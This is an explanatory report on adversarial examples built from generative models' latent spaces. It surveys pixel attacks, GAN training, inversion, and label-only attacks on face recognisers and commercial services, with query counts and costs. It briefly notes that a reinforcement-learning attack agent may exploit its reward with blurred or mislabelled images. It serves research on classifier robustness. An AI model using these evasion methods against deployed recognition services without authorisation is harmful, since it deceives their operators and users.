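# Adversarial examples from a generative model's latent space: search methods, attack agents and reward design

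## Adversarial examples, generators and latent spaces

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image classification, where changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers build these inputs mainly to find where a model fails. They call whoever builds them the attacker, even when it is the model's own developer, and they call the model being attacked the target model.

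Most adversarial examples are real images with slightly altered pixels. Others come from a generative model, a network trained on many real images to produce new ones. Its generator turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the latent space is the set of all such codes. If most codes produce realistic images, an attacker can search the latent space for images that the target model gets wrong, and the results should look realistic.

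### Small changes to pixels

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, an altered image $x' = x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ is an adversarial example if $f(x') \ne f(x)$. This definition covers untargeted attacks; in a targeted attack, $f(x')$ must equal a particular wrong label, the target class. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to any single pixel, and the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, show a classifier that recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence but misclassifies it after a change of at most 4/255 per pixel.

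The standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classification loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each pixel, takes a step that raises it, pulls the result back inside the allowed ball, and repeats:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the image back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The sign function in this $\ell_\infty$ version moves practically every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whether the pixel belongs to the bird or to the sky behind it, so the change looks like static spread over the picture.

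Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, argue that pixel perturbations, which look like static to people, show little about a network except that it can be attacked. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier in ordinary use is unlikely to meet such an input, so misclassifying one is poor evidence of how it handles natural variation.

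Why the static works at all is still in dispute. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as a major cause and perhaps the main one. A network layer usually has to represent many more features (a stripe, a beak) than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_i$ the activity of feature $i$, the layer's activation $h$ gives feature $j$ the reading

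$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

On ordinary images, few features are active and the sum stays small. An attacker can shift many unrelated features slightly, each in the direction that helps the attack, until the sum outweighs $a_j$. On this account, the resulting change looks like noise because it mixes fragments that share only their overlap with the attacked feature.

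In small synthetic networks, the superposition account predicts adversarial perturbations well. Stevinson and colleagues computed the best possible perturbation from the overlaps between features, and its cosine similarity to the perturbation PGD found was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations. Evidence from real image classifiers is more limited. Gorton and Lewis saw signs of less superposition in more robust versions of ResNet18, a common image network, but could not change superposition directly to test whether robustness would change too. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (August 2026) still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. Elimadi trained a toy network with 20 hidden units to reconstruct 100 features, 70 of them deliberately faint. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly those 70,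 even at settings where ordinary training dropped none. The result is clear, but the reconstruction task is very different from classifying photographs.

Pixel perturbations look like static but may not be pure noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that different networks produce for the same image. Much of the noise differs between networks, so it cancels out and leaves recognisable shapes such as a car tyre or a cock's crest. A pixel perturbation therefore carries information about what classifiers respond to, but extracting it takes known feature directions or a collection of networks. A generated picture is more useful to someone who wants to know what sort of picture the target model misclassifies.

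### How a GAN learns to make images

The generators in the earlier work on this subject are mostly generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced in 2014. The shared word is a nuisance: "adversarial" here refers to two networks that compete during training, and nobody is attacking a classifier. The generator $G$ turns a code $z$, drawn at random from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. They play a game over one quantity, which $D$'s updates push up and $G$'s push down:

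$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between $D$ and $G$. One or more updates make $D$ better at distinguishing a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. One update then changes $G$ to make $D$ do worse, using the gradient passed back through $D$. The generator never receives real images as input. Early in training, $D$ can reject generated images with near certainty, which makes the second term of the objective nearly flat and leaves $G$ with almost no gradient, so in practice $G$ is trained to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

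For a fixed generator whose images have distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. The game reaches its optimum when $p_g$ equals $p_{\text{data}}$ and $D^*$ is ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues prove this for models of unlimited capacity and note that the proof does not cover real networks. They also warn that $G$ can send too many codes to the same image and lose the variety of the data.

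A discriminator has limitations as a judge of realism. The formula for $D^*$ compares how common an image is among real images with how common it is among generated ones, and at the optimum of GAN training it no longer separates the two. A discriminator is also a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. The GAN itself does not provide an easy way to measure how probable an image is. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) explains that GANs focus on producing samples and are trained without an explicit probability density.

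Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, traced much of the instability of GAN training to the way the original objective measures the gap between the two distributions. With an optimal discriminator, it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Picture the real data as a vertical line segment in the plane and the generated data as a parallel segment a distance $\theta$ to the side. The divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than zero, so the generator gets no hint of which way to move. The Wasserstein (or earth-mover) distance, the least cost of carrying one heap of probability over to the other, is $|\theta|$, which has a usable slope. Real images probably fill only a thin sheet of pixel space, so two sheets that barely touch are the normal case. The new objective is

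$$\min_G \max_{D \,\in\, \text{1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

where 1-Lipschitz means that $D$'s output can never change faster than its input. $D$ now gives a score in place of a probability, and the name for it is the critic. Adding a constant to every score leaves the objective as it was, so a critic can rank two images but its score has no natural zero.

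Arjovsky and colleagues kept the critic within the limit by clipping its weights to a narrow range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) replaced the clipping with a penalty, $\lambda(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2$, at random points $\hat{x}$ on the lines between real and generated images, with $\lambda = 10$. They then trained 200 random network designs with both the penalised Wasserstein objective and the standard GAN objective. At a moderate threshold of image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with the penalised Wasserstein objective and none succeeded only with the standard one. Most of the GAN-based attacks on small images build on the penalised version.

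### Codes, labels and the way back

A latent code is much smaller than the image it produces. Zhao and colleagues generate MNIST handwritten digits, which are greyscale images of 28 by 28 (784) pixels, from codes of 64 numbers. For colour images of churches and towers, they use codes of 128 numbers to produce 12,288 values (64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each). In the MNIST case, a small step along any of the 64 code dimensions usually gives another digit, while most of the 784 directions in pixel space lead to speckle. However, an attack on codes can only reach images that the generator can produce. These lie on a surface of at most 64 dimensions inside the 784-dimensional pixel space, and most real digits will sit at least slightly off it.

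A plain GAN also gives no control over which digit it generates. A class-conditional generator $g(z, y)$ takes the desired label $y$ along with the code $z$. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that searches the codes of such a generator from scratch. Its GAN has an auxiliary classifier $c$, which adds the term $-\log c(y \mid g(z,y))$ to the generator's loss. This term falls as $c$ assigns a higher probability to $y$. The attacker therefore knows from the start what each image is supposed to show.

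To start from an existing photograph, the attacker needs its code, and GANs have no built-in way of getting one, as Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, point out. Inversion supplies it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define it as the search for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. Gradient descent on $z$ gives good reconstructions slowly. An encoder network that maps images straight to codes is fast but loses detail, sometimes including whose face it is. Hybrids let an encoder make the first guess and refine it by descent, and as of that survey no method was both quick and accurate. This report's word for whatever does the job, network or procedure, is an inverter; Zhao and colleagues train one so that they can search the codes around a real input.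 Whatever difference remains between $G(z^*)$ and $x$ after a good inversion is useful in its own right. Creswell and Bharath use it to find out which attributes of a dataset a GAN has failed to model.

### Doing without the norm bound

The bound on $\delta$ does more than keep the change small. It also settles the right answer: if $x$ is a 7 and $x'$ is almost identical, then $x'$ is a 7 and nobody has to look at it. Once an attacker gives up the bound, the right answer has to come from somewhere else. Song and colleagues bring in an oracle $o$, in effect human judgement, which assigns a label to every image in a set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look legitimate to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any member of

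$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

This set includes their formal version of norm-bounded adversarial examples and every ordinary test image that the classifier gets wrong. Any imperfect classifier therefore has unrestricted adversarial examples, so showing that they exist is not a discovery. The interesting problems are finding them on demand and identifying what they have in common.

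Nobody can write down $\mathcal{O}$, so a class-conditional generator is the obvious substitute. If the generator were perfect, its outputs over all codes and labels would be exactly $\mathcal{O}$, and every image would show the label the attacker asked for. Any case of $f(g(z,y)) \ne y$ would then be an error, and no human would need to check the image. GAN training moves the generator closer to this ideal by pulling $p_g$ towards $p_{\text{data}}$.

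Real generators cannot produce some legitimate images, so a search that finds no errors is weak evidence that the target model is robust. They also produce bad images, which is a bigger problem because a search for disagreement between $f$ and the requested label selects for them. Suppose that for every 100 codes, a generator asked for a "1" produces two images that are not recognizable 1s, and the target model misclassifies one of the other 98. If the target model also doesn't classify the two bad images as 1s, the search returns three "errors", two of which are the generator's. The generator's share of these errors grows as the target model improves, and with a perfect classifier all of them would be the generator's.

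Song and colleagues showed each candidate adversarial image to five crowd workers and took the majority label. For images generated against one defended MNIST classifier, this label matched the intended digit in 86.6% of cases overall, but in only 48.3% of cases where the intended digit was "1". More than half of the apparent successes for that digit were therefore not valid adversarial examples.

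### What the attacker can see

How an attacker searches depends on access to the target model. The generator is normally the attacker's own and fully open. With white-box access, the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute its gradients and backpropagate them through the generator to the latent code. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If the model returns a confidence score for each class (the score-based case), the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one coordinate at a time and observing the scores. On MNIST, each estimate takes 784 extra queries in pixel space and 64 in latent space. If the model returns only a label (the decision-only case), most small changes don't affect the output, so the attacker has to keep sampling until the label flips, as Zhao and colleagues do.

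Guo and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge of the target model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. These attackers, and those who cannot query the target at all, can build an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

Reinforcement learning offers another way to work from outputs alone. An agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy $\pi_\phi(a \mid s)$, usually a network with parameters $\phi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For an attack agent the state might be the current latent code together with the target model's output, the action a new code or a change to the old one, and the reward a number that rises when the target model errs. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, tries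 actions and updates

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action and $b$ is a baseline, such as the recent average. Actions that paid better than usual become more likely. The update differentiates only the policy, so the reward can come from a model whose gradients the attacker never sees. The estimate is noisy, though, and it can take a great many queries to average the noise away.

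### Three ways to use a generator

The most direct method keeps the generator's weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for a code $z$ that makes $\ell_{\text{adv}}(f(g_\theta(z)))$ small, where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is a loss that is low when the target model $f$ errs. This preserves the generator's original quality, but each new adversarial example requires a new search.

An attacker can instead train $\theta$ to lower the average of that loss over random codes, usually with extra terms to keep the images realistic. Generating each example then takes a single pass through the network, but the training can overwrite what the weights had encoded about real images. Casper and colleagues use a pretrained generator, and contrast this with work that trains the network for the attack, often to output a small perturbation that is added to a natural image.

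The attacker can instead leave the generator as it is and train an attack agent to choose the codes, adjusting $\phi$ so that codes drawn from $\pi_\phi$ earn a high reward. The search happens while training the policy, which can then be reused on new inputs, and the generator keeps what it learned about realistic images. But the agent will learn to produce whatever earns a high reward, including blurred or mislabelled images if those are the easiest way to make the target model fail.

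## Searching around a real input

An attacker who wants to know how a target model handles one particular image can explore that image's neighbours in latent space. Zhao and colleagues find the code of the real input and then look for the nearest code whose decoded image gets a different answer from the target model. For an input $x$, a generator $G$, an inverter $I$ and a target model $f$, they look for

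$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x)$$

The constraint compares two predictions of the same model, so the attacker needs no labels. The search doesn't need gradients either, so it can be used on models that have none, such as random forests.

### Widening rings

Zhao and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty on unlabelled images, 60,000 of them for MNIST. They then train an inverter to match it. For MNIST, the inverter is two fully connected layers on top of the critic's last hidden layer, so it reuses features that the critic has already learned. Its loss for images is

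$$\min_I \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|z - I(G(z))\|, \quad \lambda = 1$$

The first term of the inverter's loss penalises any difference between a real image and the image the generator reconstructs from its code. The second penalises any difference between a random code and the code the inverter recovers from the image generated from it. With the first term alone, the inverter could map images to codes far outside the Gaussian on which the generator trained, where a small step might produce almost any image.

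The search itself is simple:

1. Compute the code $z' = I(x)$ and record the prediction $f(x)$.
2. Draw 5,000 random offsets with lengths between $r$ and $r + 0.01$, starting from $r = 0$, and add each one to $z'$.
3. Decode the resulting codes and query the target model on every image.
4. If no prediction changes, increase $r$ by 0.01 and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the successful code closest to $z'$.

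The results on digits are often easy to describe. For example, LeNet, an early convolutional network, classifies a 5 as a 3 after the search dims the digit's vertical stroke.

The same search works on sentences, even though words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn sentences into continuous codes, and attacked classifiers that decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Given a premise about a man grilling, the simplest classifier correctly labelled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction, but labelled "The man is walking by the dog" an entailment. They also searched for failures in the October 2017 version of Google Translate. Translation has no classes, so they counted an attack as successful when an English sentence contained two verbs and its German translation only one. The search found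 "People sitting in a living room eating", whose German translation omitted "eating".

### What the search costs

Random sampling takes many queries. LeNet's adversarial examples lay at a mean latent distance of 1.61. For illustration, searching out to that distance in rings 0.01 wide, with 5,000 samples per ring, would take 161 rings and 805,000 queries for a single digit.

Zhao and colleagues' faster version works from coarse to fine, starting with a wide ball around $z'$ instead of a thin ring. If any sample in the ball changes the prediction, the distance of the closest one becomes the new outer limit, and sampling starts again over the whole smaller ball. If none does, the search sets aside the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely, using the same number of samples. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the search steps inwards from its best distance, one thin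 ring at a time, and stops after a fixed number of empty rings in a row. This version was about four times faster and gave similar results. If the speedup came entirely from making fewer queries, the count would fall from 805,000 to roughly 200,000.

Either search returns an upper bound on the smallest distance, and the bound can be loose. Suppose the boundary where the prediction changes is a flat plane near $z'$. In 64 dimensions, most random directions run almost parallel to the plane, so at twice the plane's distance from $z'$, only about one direction in 90,000 crosses it. A ring of 5,000 samples at that distance will usually miss. In this simplified case, the search would report roughly double the true minimum.

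### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

Zhao and colleagues propose the distance $\Delta z = \|z^* - z'\|$ as a measure of robustness, because a model is harder to fool if the search has to go further. They ran the faster search on 100 MNIST test images and 1,260 test sentences.

| Task | Target model | Test accuracy | Mean $\Delta z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 |
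| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 |
| Entailment | Word-embedding classifier | 62.04% | 0.12 |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 |

The more accurate model had the larger mean distance on both tasks, and LeNet's adversarial example was the more distant of the two for 78% of the digits. Zhao and colleagues then trained 80 MNIST classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data. They report a strong correlation between test accuracy and mean distance but give no coefficient in the text. They conclude that the distance can help evaluate a black-box model without labelled data. Models can only be compared this way if they share a generator and inverter, because another generator may stretch its latent space differently. The entailment models' smaller distances therefore don't show that they are more fragile than the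 digit classifiers.

A small human study was consistent with this. For 20 digits, with 13 responses per question, people judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet. They also picked the random forest's image as closer to the original 87% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then compared their LeNet examples with ones from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step in pixel space, and people judged the latent changes more natural in 78% of responses. The questionnaire did not ask which digit people saw.

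### A model of noise, and a search by gradient

A Euclidean distance between codes needs some justification, since nothing so far says that a short step in latent space is a likely change in the world. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, supply one by defining what natural noise on a code would be. If a code $l$ comes from a standard Gaussian and one simply adds Gaussian noise of size $\epsilon$, each coordinate ends up with variance $1 + \epsilon^2$, too spread out for the generator. Their noise model divides the excess out:

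$$l' = \frac{l + \epsilon\,\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}, \quad \delta \sim N(0, I)$$

The noisy code $l'$ still follows the standard Gaussian for any $\epsilon$, so the generator should decode it as well as any other code. It stays close to $l$ when $\epsilon$ is near zero and is practically a fresh random code when $\epsilon$ is very large.

The division also pulls the starting point towards the origin, so at $\epsilon = 1$ the noisy codes centre on $0.707\,l$. The probability density of an offset $\Delta$ from that centre depends only on its length $\|\Delta\|_2$, and shorter offsets are more likely. All offsets at least as likely as a given one therefore form a ball.

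Buzhinsky and colleagues search this ball with a version of PGD. They train a separate generator $G_y$ for each class $y$ and minimise the margin

$$s_y - \max_{j \ne y} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the target model's score for class $j$ on the image $G_y(l/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2} + \Delta)$. A negative margin means a misclassification. The search follows the gradient of this margin, so it needs white-box access. To find the shortest successful offset, they start from $\Delta = 0$ with small steps, and they can restart from other points inside a ball that shrinks to the best length found so far. The metric is the average of these shortest lengths, divided by the square root of the number of latent dimensions.

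They compared five small convolutional classifiers on each of three tasks: MNIST digits, the gender labels of CelebA face photographs, and bedrooms versus churches from the LSUN scene dataset. Some had trained on images with visible Gaussian noise, which made them much more robust in pixel space. On CelebA, fooling the noise-trained classifier took pixel changes 3.5 times as large as fooling the ordinary one (a scaled $\ell_2$ length of 0.0143 against 0.0041). In latent space, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, fooling them took almost the same change (0.0957 against 0.0972). On LSUN, the noise-trained classifier was over five times as robust in pixel space but slightly less robust in latent space. On both datasets, latent robustness correlated with accuracy on clean images rather than with pixel robustness. On MNIST, pixel and latent robustness rose together.

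Latent distance is therefore related to ordinary accuracy in two quite different searches, so it is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when labels are missing, but it may add little when a labelled test set exists. The 2020 evidence comes from classifiers of about 300,000 parameters, and Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect search overestimates robustness and could rank the classifiers wrongly.

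The noise model also did not guarantee good images. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, roughly half of the shortest CelebA perturbations produced visual artefacts, although the perturbed codes were more probable under the Gaussian than the originals. The stronger pull towards the origin at $\epsilon = 1$ gave better images. On MNIST, the successful offsets were so long that they moved the codes outside the region where the generators had been trained.

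### Searching with labels only

A commercial service typically doesn't expose its gradients, and it charges for queries. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) gives a price of $0.001 per query at Clarifai, an image-recognition company, so the illustrative 805,000 queries would cost $805 for one image. The paper's attack, Latent-HSJA, uses only the predicted label and stays within 20,000 queries.

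It gets there by starting from the other end. Zhao and colleagues leave the source image and walk until the label changes. Latent-HSJA begins with an image that the target model already assigns to the target class, and moves that image's code towards the source image's code without ever losing the target label. The setting is face recognition, with StyleGAN2 as the generator. Its codes here have 18 vectors of 512 numbers, 9,216 in all, for faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. An encoder network supplies the codes $w_{src}$ and $w_{trg}$ of the two photographs, and the attack solves

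$$\min_{w} \|w - w_{src}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(w)) = y_{trg}$$

with HopSkipJump (HSJA), an existing decision-only method for pixels. Each round begins with a binary search along the line between the current code and $w_{src}$ for the last point that keeps the target label. Near that boundary point, the attack queries small random offsets. It adds up those that keep the label and subtracts those that lose it, which gives an estimate of the direction leading away from the boundary. A step in that direction makes room for the next binary search to get closer to the source.

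The attack keeps the target label throughout, so its success rate is always 100% and carries no information. What varies is how much the result still looks like the source person. Na and colleagues measured this with SIM, a face-identity similarity (higher is closer), and LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a network's features (lower is closer). Against a ResNet18 trained to recognise 307 people, they compared pixel HSJA with their latent version:

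| Queries | Pixel HSJA (SIM / LPIPS) | Latent-HSJA (SIM / LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 / 0.313 | 0.665 / 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 / 0.132 | 0.797 / 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 / 0.067 | 0.811 / 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 / 0.029 | 0.819 / 0.049 |

With few queries, the latent search does much better than the pixel attack. If stopped early, the latent search still produces a face, while the pixel attack produces a visible blend of two photographs with noise on top. The latent search almost stops improving after 5,000 queries, and by 20,000 the pixel attack is better on both measures. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

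With Clarifai's permission, they also attacked its celebrity recogniser, which can identify more than 10,000 people. Over five random pairs, with about 20,000 queries each, SIM averaged 0.694 and LPIPS 0.125, clearly worse than against their own model. With only five pairs, the test shows little more than that the attack can run against a real service.

### When the inverter is wrong

All of these attacks on real images search around a reconstruction and treat it as the input. In Zhao and colleagues' search, a sample succeeds if $f(G(\tilde z))$ differs from $f(x)$, the prediction on the original. If the target model already predicts something different for the reconstruction $G(I(x))$, samples in the first ring will probably succeed, and the search will report a distance near zero. The target model then looks fragile because of the inverter's error. One extra query on the reconstruction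 would reveal such cases.

On LSUN, Buzhinsky and colleagues' five classifiers labelled 92.1% to 97.3% of reconstructions correctly, compared with 93.5% to 98.0% of the originals. On CelebA, the ordinary classifier did better on reconstructions (98.4%) than on the photographs (97.5%). The researchers reconstructed each face with a model trained only on that face's class, which may have smoothed away the unusual details that made some faces hard to classify. Inversion can therefore raise a target model's measured accuracy as well as lower it.

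Na and colleagues avoided the false successes by keeping only images whose reconstruction got the same label as the photograph, so their results apply to faces that invert well. Their similarity scores compare the latent method's adversarial image with the reconstruction $G(w_{src})$, while pixel HSJA's image is compared with the photograph, so the latent method isn't penalized for anything the encoder lost. Its early lead in the table is large enough that it is probably real, but it would be smaller if both methods were scored against the same reference.

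A more exact reconstruction does not always help, because a search needs a code whose neighbours also decode sensibly, and reconstruction error measures only the code itself. Na and colleagues found that optimising the code by gradient descent can overfit, giving a code that reproduces that one image but behaves badly once the attack starts to move it. A trained encoder worked better. But Zhao and colleagues improved their examples by fine-tuning the inverter's code. The difference may lie in how far each optimisation strays from the codes an encoder would produce.

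### Putting the change back on the photograph

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sidestep most of the inversion error with a residual step. Their encoder $E$ and decoder $G$ form an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and restore them. For a photograph $x_0$ with code $z_s = E(x_0)$, a candidate code $z$ gives the image

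$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)\right)$$

where clipping keeps pixel values in range. At $z = z_s$ the two decoded images cancel, leaving the untouched photograph. Away from that point, the attack adds only the difference between two decodings, so detail that the autoencoder cannot reproduce stays in the picture. When Khine and colleagues removed the step and used $G(z)$ directly, the images came out blurred and discoloured.

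The search takes its geometry from CGBA, a pixel-space attack. Starting from a boundary code $z_b$, the attack uses random queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, much as HopSkipJump does. It then draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from $z_s$ to $z_b$ and bisects along the arc to find another boundary point. Every other point on the arc is closer to $z_s$ than $z_b$ is, so each new boundary point makes the change smaller, even where the boundary curves sharply.

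Khine and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet image pairs per model. In targeted attacks on ResNet50 with 10,000 queries, the mean $\ell_2$ change was 12.8 for their latent method, 21.6 for pixel HSJA and 77.9 for CGBA. Their headline claim of a sixfold reduction is relative to CGBA; relative to HSJA, the stronger baseline in this test, the reduction is about 1.7-fold. In untargeted attacks on the same model, the latent method reached 7.3 after 1,000 queries, compared with 23.0 for CGBA. Pixel methods still did better in some tests, such as untargeted attacks on a Vision Transformer, where the mean change after 10,000 queries was 1.7 for CGBA and 3.1 for the latent method. In targeted attacks on an adversarially trained Vision Transformer, the latent method had the smallest mean change, 17.1 after 10,000 queries.

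The targeted results may depend on more access than the threat model allows. To get a starting code in the target class, the attack sometimes fine-tunes the code with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. A decision-only attacker, who sees only labels, would need a substitute classifier to compute that gradient.

Khine and colleagues also compare their results on faces with Latent-HSJA's. At 10,000 queries on the identity task, they report an LPIPS of 0.0029 for their method and 0.053 for Latent-HSJA. The second figure comes from Na and colleagues, who used their own classifier and image pairs, so this was not a head-to-head test. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real advantage for Khine and colleagues' method in staying close to the source.

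The paper attributes the improvement partly to dimension. If codes have $k$ numbers, the decoder's images form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, and the paper proves that the set of all differences $G(y) - G(x)$ has at most $2k$. This is an upper bound for the case where both codes vary. The attack fixes one code at $z_s$, so before clipping, its candidates form a shifted copy of the decoder's original surface, with no extra dimensions. A simpler explanation is that the shifted surface passes exactly through the photograph, while the original surface misses it.

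The residual step adds the difference of two decodings to a photograph, and the result might not be an image the decoder could produce. The latent space therefore no longer provides evidence that the result is realistic, so Khine and colleagues rely on the image's closeness to the original instead, as pixel attacks do. Their method is good at finding small changes with few queries, but it is less suited to finding a different, natural-looking picture that the target model gets wrong.

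### When the true label changes

A small distance in latent space is a less reliable sign that two images look alike than a small distance in pixels. For a small offset $\Delta$, the image changes by approximately $J_G(z)\,\Delta$, where $J_G(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code $z$. This matrix varies from code to code and stretches some directions much more than others, so one offset can barely change the image while another of the same length changes it obviously. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that the shortest latent offsets that fooled their noise-trained classifiers were no longer than those that fooled the ordinary ones, but changed the image more, both in pixel distance and to the eye.

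Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small latent changes keep an image in its class, and that large ones can move it into another. Their church and tower images come close to changing class. To make a classifier with 71.3% accuracy label a church as a tower, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. If the new image contains a tower, "tower" is a defensible label, and the example may not show a classifier error.

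The risk grows as the target model becomes more accurate. A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the true class changes, so a search starting from a 5 would have to continue until it reached a real 3. It would then report a large distance and an "adversarial example" that the model had classified correctly. The human ratings are consistent with a shift in this direction. People found 81% of the altered sentences similar to the originals when the target was the LSTM, but only 58% when it was the more accurate TreeLSTM. Zhao and colleagues argue that the distance remains useful for comparing models, since a model deserves a high score if its answer changes only when the true class does. That argument supports using the average distance, but it does not make the individual images evidence of mistakes.

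Using a generator trained on a single class, as Buzhinsky and colleagues do, makes the search less likely to change the image's true class, provided that the generator has learned that class well. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 images made by perturbing the style or noise inputs of a StyleGAN generator, and the majority label matched the true one for 99.2% of them. The images were of scenes and objects from LSUN, and the figure applies only to that generator and attack. For faces, Na and colleagues found that the adversarial image was sometimes unusable even when its latent code was very close to the source's.

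*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating unrestricted adversarial examples with human judges, treats a limit on latent distance as a way to keep an image near the data manifold, the region that realistic images occupy. Such a limit does not ensure that the image looks like the original. A search that starts from a 5 could produce a realistic 3, which is also on the manifold, so a person still has to check which digit the image shows.

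## Searching from scratch with a class-conditional generator

A search that starts from a real image can only find errors near that image. An attacker with a class-conditional generator can start without a real image by picking a class, drawing a random latent code and adjusting it until the target model misclassifies the generated image. Song and colleagues (2018) adjust the code by gradient descent, which requires white-box access. Other researchers have since used evolutionary search, which needs only the target model's outputs.

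### The loss, term by term

Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a 3 that the target model reads as an 8. The intended class $y_s$ is then 3 and the target class $y_t$ is 8. The attack draws a starting code $z^0$ from a standard Gaussian and searches for a code $z$ that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; |z_j - z^0_j| - \epsilon\right) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid g(z, y_s))$$

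Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the target model's probability for label $y$, $c(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the GAN's auxiliary classifier, and $m$ is the length of the code.

The first term falls as the target model becomes more confident that the picture shows an 8. Without it, nothing would drive the search towards an error, so the attacker would get ordinary samples from the generator.

The second term keeps the code close to where it started. Each coordinate can move by up to $\epsilon$ without adding to the loss, but any further movement increases it. With the MNIST settings for targeted attacks ($\lambda_1 = 50$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), moving every coordinate by 0.3 adds 10 to the loss, which cancels the gain from raising the target class's probability from 1 in 22,000 to near certainty. Song and colleagues include this term for variety, because without it every search for a given class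 might end at the same image. It probably helps realism too, since the generator was trained to decode codes drawn from this Gaussian.

The third term rises if the auxiliary classifier stops classifying the image as a 3. Without it, the search could satisfy the first term by closing the loops of the 3, which would make a real 8. The term works best if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assume is roughly true. If both misclassify the same image, the first and third terms conflict, so the search tends to miss errors that the classifiers share.

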